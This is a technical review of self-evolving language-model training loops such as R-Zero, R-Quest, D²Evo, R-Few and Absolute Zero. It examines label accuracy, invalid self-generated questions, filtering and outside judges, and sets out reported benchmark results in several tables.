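In DiagEvo, accuracy in the fifth round was 72%. A separate model compares an answer that missed the label with one that matched it and describes where the reasoning first went wrong. Later questions then target that weakness. If the label is wrong, the "mistake" may be the correct reasoning, so a more accurate label improves both the training signal and the choice of later questions.

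R-Zero's benchmark scores eventually fall too. In Huang and colleagues' tests, the smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, peaked after one round, and the 4-billion-parameter model after three. When Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) reran R-Zero in *D2Evo*, both the 4B and 8B models did best after the first round. The papers also report different averages for the untrained 4B model, 42.6% and 46.2%, so scores are comparable only within a paper.

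### Invalid questions in R-Zero's training data

The questions themselves can be invalid, not just their labels. In *Questioning the Questions*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), who include R-Zero's first author, drew 200 questions from each of R-Zero's first five rounds and had GPT-5.6 Sol judge whether each was valid. The valid share fell from 76.5% in the first round to 39.5% in the fifth.

The filter made this worse. In the fifth round, only 27.64% of the questions it retained were valid. The published percentages fit a filter that kept 34 of the 79 valid questions in the sample and 89 of the 121 invalid ones. In the terms used for human reviewers, its detection rate d was about 26%, and it wrongly rejected a share f of about 57% of the sound questions. Rejecting questions at random would have left a smaller share of invalid ones. (The filter in this study kept questions with up to eight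 matching answers out of ten, one more than in the first R-Zero paper.)

A larger sample of retained questions from all five rounds included 1,317 that GPT-5.6 Sol judged invalid:

| Fault | Share of invalid questions |
|---|---|
| Contradiction | 28.9% |
| No solution | 27.5% |
| Ambiguity | 23.9% |
| Missing information | 13.7% |
| Poorly formed or other | 6.0% |

More than half of these questions contradict themselves or have no solution, yet the Solver's answers agreed often enough for the questions to pass. The generator in MATH² similarly made up angles to solve an equation that no sine value can satisfy, but a person could reject that question.

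The questions also became repetitive. In the fifth round, three types of question made up 59.5% of a sample of 200. R-Zero penalizes a question more when more questions share similar wording, but small changes in wording or notation split the largest type into 22 groups. Each group was small, so its questions lost little of their reward.

In Li and colleagues' runs, the 4B model's score rose from 46.2% to 49.1% by the third round, then fell to 34.6% by the tenth.

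### What happened when the invalid questions were repaired

Scores fell as invalid questions increased, but repetition and wrong labels were also increasing, so the invalid questions may not have caused the fall. Li and colleagues therefore trained the 4B model on two matched sets of 1,273 questions. Both contained the same 766 valid questions. One also had 507 invalid questions, and the other had repaired versions of them. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote the repaired versions, trying to keep the subject and difficulty the same.

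| Training set | Average on seven mathematics benchmarks |
|---|---|
| None | 46.17% |
| 766 valid and 507 invalid questions | 46.54% |
| 766 valid and 507 repaired questions | 49.91% |

The two models did about equally well early in training, but the first, with 40% of its questions invalid, ended almost where it had started. It gained only about a tenth as much as the second. This is the most direct evidence here that invalid questions harm training.

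The comparison was limited to one small model, and a stronger model's repairs might have improved a question in ways other than making it valid. It also lacked a third set with only the 766 valid questions. Training a model on that set would have shown whether the invalid questions were harmful (if it reached 49%) or only took up space that useful questions could have filled (if it reached only 46.5%).

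### The judge is also a model

GPT-5.6 Sol flagged questions as invalid, repaired them, and later supplied the answers used to measure label accuracy. People reviewed some doubtful reference answers, but Li and colleagues don't report a human check of how often the model detected invalid questions or wrongly flagged valid ones.

The exact percentages are therefore uncertain, but checker error is less likely to explain the rise, because constant error rates can't turn a flat trend into a rising one. Suppose GPT-5.6 Sol catches 90% of invalid questions and wrongly flags 10% of valid ones. The correction used for benchmark audits then gives a true invalid share of 17% in the first round and 63% in the fifth, close to the reported 23.5% and 60.5%.

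But the error rates may not be constant. In *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision*, Yu, Liang and colleagues (2025) found that R-Zero's questions become much longer as training continues, and a model may raise more false alarms on long, convoluted questions. The published instructions for labelling the larger sample also count a question as invalid if the model can't judge it reliably, so sound but difficult questions could be marked invalid. A mathematician could settle much of this by reading 100 questions from the first round and 100 from the fifth without knowing which was which, and many reviewers could do the same for questions at this level.

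The benchmark scores are a more independent measure, because they depend on answer keys that GPT-5.6 Sol didn't write. The repaired set's advantage would be hard to explain if the model's verdicts had been mostly wrong.

### Teaching the Solver to reject questions

Li and colleagues' remedy, R-Quest, lets the Solver reject a question as invalid. Before the loop starts, the Solver trains on 1,943 R-Zero questions that GPT-5.6 Sol has classified. The Solver earns 1 for a correct answer or a correct rejection, loses 0.5 for rejecting a valid question, and gets 0 for other mistakes. Without the penalty, it could reject every difficult question.

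Inside the loop, the Solver first examines each new question nine times. If it rejects the question more than half the time, the Challenger gets a negative reward. Otherwise the Solver answers the question ten times, and the vote works much as before. An unchanged copy of the original model also compares the question with eight others from the batch, and the Challenger gets no reward if any is essentially the same exercise. If 10% of the batch is the same type of exercise, a question of that type has about a 0.9⁸ = 43% chance of passing. If 30% is, the chance is about 6%.

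After ten rounds, R-Quest's model reached its highest score, 51.9%, while R-Zero's model scored 34.6%. Performance still collapsed in the later rounds without the validity check. Without the repetition check, it declined less and stayed above the starting point.

The Solver was only moderately accurate at judging whether questions were valid. On 297 questions held out from training, the tenth-round Solver rejected 86% of the invalid ones, but the published figures imply that it also rejected about 40% of the valid ones. If it filtered a pool of questions once, and 60% of them were invalid, about 26% of the questions it kept would be invalid. But the Challenger also learns from the rejections. From the fourth round onwards, GPT-5.6 Sol judged 94.5% to 97.5% of the Challenger's new, unfiltered questions to be valid.

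That last figure needs the most caution because the Solver learned what counts as invalid from GPT-5.6 Sol, the Challenger learned to satisfy the Solver, and GPT-5.6 Sol then judged the outcome. If GPT-5.6 Sol misses some kind of fault, the Solver probably learned to miss it too, and the final measurement wouldn't reveal it.

### Real problems as anchors

D²Evo, a system by Zhang and colleagues, generates problems close to existing ones. It starts with 3,180 problems from a public collection, chosen because GPT-5.2's answers match the stored ones. In each round, the model attempts each problem 32 times, and the problems it solves only some of the time become anchors. The model then reads an anchor with a worked solution and writes a new problem on the same subject at similar difficulty. A majority vote determines the new problem's reference answer, and GPT-5.2 checks it. The model then trains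 on the anchors and new problems together.

The questions became harder while agreement on their answers rose:

| Questions written by | Difficulty, 4B | Label matches GPT-5.2, 4B | Label matches GPT-5.2, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | Not given | 33.7% | 36.1% |
| Round 1 | 58.1 | 64.5% | 65.7% |
| Round 2 | 70.7 | 70.8% | 72.1% |
| Round 3 | 73.9 | 76.5% | 75.3% |

Difficulty here is the percentage of attempts on which the untrained model fails. The result is good evidence that harder self-generated questions need not have worse labels. The 4B model's average mathematics score also rose in every round, reaching 51.4%. It reached 48.7% when trained on the real anchors alone, so the generated problems contributed to the gain.

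Zhang and colleagues got these percentages by having the final Solver answer the questions from every round, which isolates changes in the questions. The percentages don't describe the labels used in training, when an earlier, weaker Solver voted on each question and GPT-5.2 then checked the result. The final Solver had also trained on labels that passed GPT-5.2's check, so some of its agreement with GPT-5.2 may come from that.

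Two models can also agree on the answer to a faulty question. One of the second-round examples that Zhang and colleagues print asks for the sum of the infinite geometric series 5/3 − 5/4 + 25/48 − 125/384 + ... The series isn't geometric, because the ratio between successive terms changes from −3/4 to −5/12. A solver who looks only at the first two terms will get 20/21, and if both models did this, the question would count as having a correct label. A first-round example describes a triangle whose three given points lie on one line. None of the printed third-round examples contains such a contradiction, which fits the reported improvement, though there are only six of them.

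R-Few, a system by Yu and colleagues, uses a small amount of human data but no stronger model to check the labels. The human data is 1% or 5% of WebInstruct, a set of 232,000 questions from the web. R-Few gives the Challenger up to five of these questions as examples before it writes a new one, and trains the Solver on a mixture of human and generated questions.

| Training | 4B model | 8B model |
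|---|---|---|
| None | 41.9% | 49.9% |
| R-Zero | 48.2% | 53.7% |
| R-Few with about 2,300 human questions | 49.9% | 55.1% |
| R-Few with about 11,600 human questions | 50.7% | 56.7% |
| General-Reasoner, trained on all 232,000 | 54.3% | 56.0% |

These are averages over nine benchmarks in mathematics and general reasoning. For the larger model, using 5% of the human data gave slightly better results than using all of it. The questions stayed about the same length, while R-Zero's grew longer and at first became less varied.

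R-Few's gain over R-Zero could come from better generated questions or from training on the human ones, which count double in the Solver's reward. Yu and colleagues tested removing several other components, but they did not test showing the human questions only to the Challenger. That test would show whether a few good examples are enough to keep the generated questions sound.

### Answers from running code

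*Absolute Zero* (2025) describes a system that also invents its own tasks but gets the answers from Python. Suppose the model writes a program that squares a number and adds the digits of the result, and chooses 37 as the input. Python computes 37² = 1,369 and returns 19. The model then has to predict that output without running the program.

The label is right because the question asks only what the program returns. There is no written problem to misread, unlike in AutoCode, where a program could misread the problem and still agree with its tests. The Challenger's reward is one minus the Solver's success rate, or zero if the Solver never succeeds, so the reward is highest for the hardest tasks that the Solver can sometimes do.

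Relying on Python to check answers allows a much narrower range of questions. Python can't be used to check whether a geometry problem is well-posed unless someone first turns it into a program, and then the translation needs checking. Correct labels also didn't produce the best scores in mathematics. In Huang and colleagues' comparison, Absolute Zero's 4B model averaged 46.4%, against 49.9% for R-Zero at its peak, and the 8B models scored 52.7% and 53.7% respectively. Training on mathematics with many wrong labels apparently helped more, for a few rounds, than training on programs with correct ones. Yu and colleagues report that Absolute Zero's performance can also level off or decline.

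Correct feedback seems to matter more as training runs for more rounds. *CoEvo* (2026) trains a model to trace causes through industrial systems and uses an outside oracle to check its reasoning. Over eight rounds, the share of correct causal paths rose from 41.3% to 92.1%. A version rewarded only for outcomes peaked in the third round and then got worse, much as R-Zero did.

### What the more stable loops take from outside

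| System | Outside ingredient | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| R-Zero | None after the starting model | Peaks by round three, then declines |
| R-Quest | GPT-5.6 Sol's verdicts and answers on 1,943 questions | Best score in round ten |
| DiagEvo | A separate model that diagnoses mistakes | Higher scores than R-Zero |
| D²Evo | Real problems with answers, and GPT-5.2 to check labels | Improves in all three rounds |
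| R-Few | 2,300 to 11,600 human questions | Levels off later than R-Zero |
| Absolute Zero | Python | Improves, but can level off |

None of the systems that improve on R-Zero relies only on the Solver's votes. R-Quest comes closest because it calls no stronger model once the loop has started, but it mixes the original GPT-5.6 Sol labels into every round of training.

In R-Quest and D²Evo, the outside judge is far more capable than the 4B and 8B models being trained. A developer training the strongest available model would have no such judge. People could judge the questions instead, as long as they can still assess them. Reviewing R-Quest's 1,943 starting questions would take them about 320 hours, assuming ten minutes per question. Reviewing the same number of research-level problems would take far longer, and the reviewers would miss many of the faults.

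Outside material also helps only if it keeps correcting the loop's errors. *False Frontiers* (2026) studied systems in which a model writes questions and labels from source documents and is rewarded based on a Solver's results on new questions. If the Solver has learned a wrong label from a document, it may repeat the mistake on a later question from the same document, and the system counts this as success. Rechecking the labels with the same model removed only part of the problem. The paper proposes dividing the documents into two groups and having a Solver trained on one group score questions from the other, so that it can't repeat an error it learned from the same source.

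### How many wrong labels training can tolerate

In the third round of Huang and colleagues' R-Zero, the model was still improving even though 37% of the sampled labels differed from GPT-4o's answers. R-Quest's model had its best benchmark score in the tenth round, when the majority answer was right on only 54.7% of the valid questions sampled. Training can apparently still improve a model when a large minority of the labels are wrong, perhaps because the correct labels reinforce methods that work on many questions, while the mistakes are less consistent.

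R-Zero shows a limit to this kind of training. By its tenth round, the majority answer was right on about 2% of valid questions. The model still scored 34.6% on the benchmarks, so it had retained most of its mathematical ability. It failed mainly on the kinds of question it had been generating, where earlier rounds may have repeatedly rewarded the same wrong answers.

These figures come from whole training runs, in which the questions, labels and model all changed together. The repair experiment is better controlled, but it measured the harm from invalid questions rather than from wrong labels on sound ones. To measure the harm from wrong labels alone, researchers could take 1,000 sound questions with known answers and replace 10%, 30% or 50% of the answers, using arbitrary numbers in one version and the model's most common mistake in another. If training on the second version does much more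 damage, overall label accuracy will be a poor guide to how safe the labels are for training.
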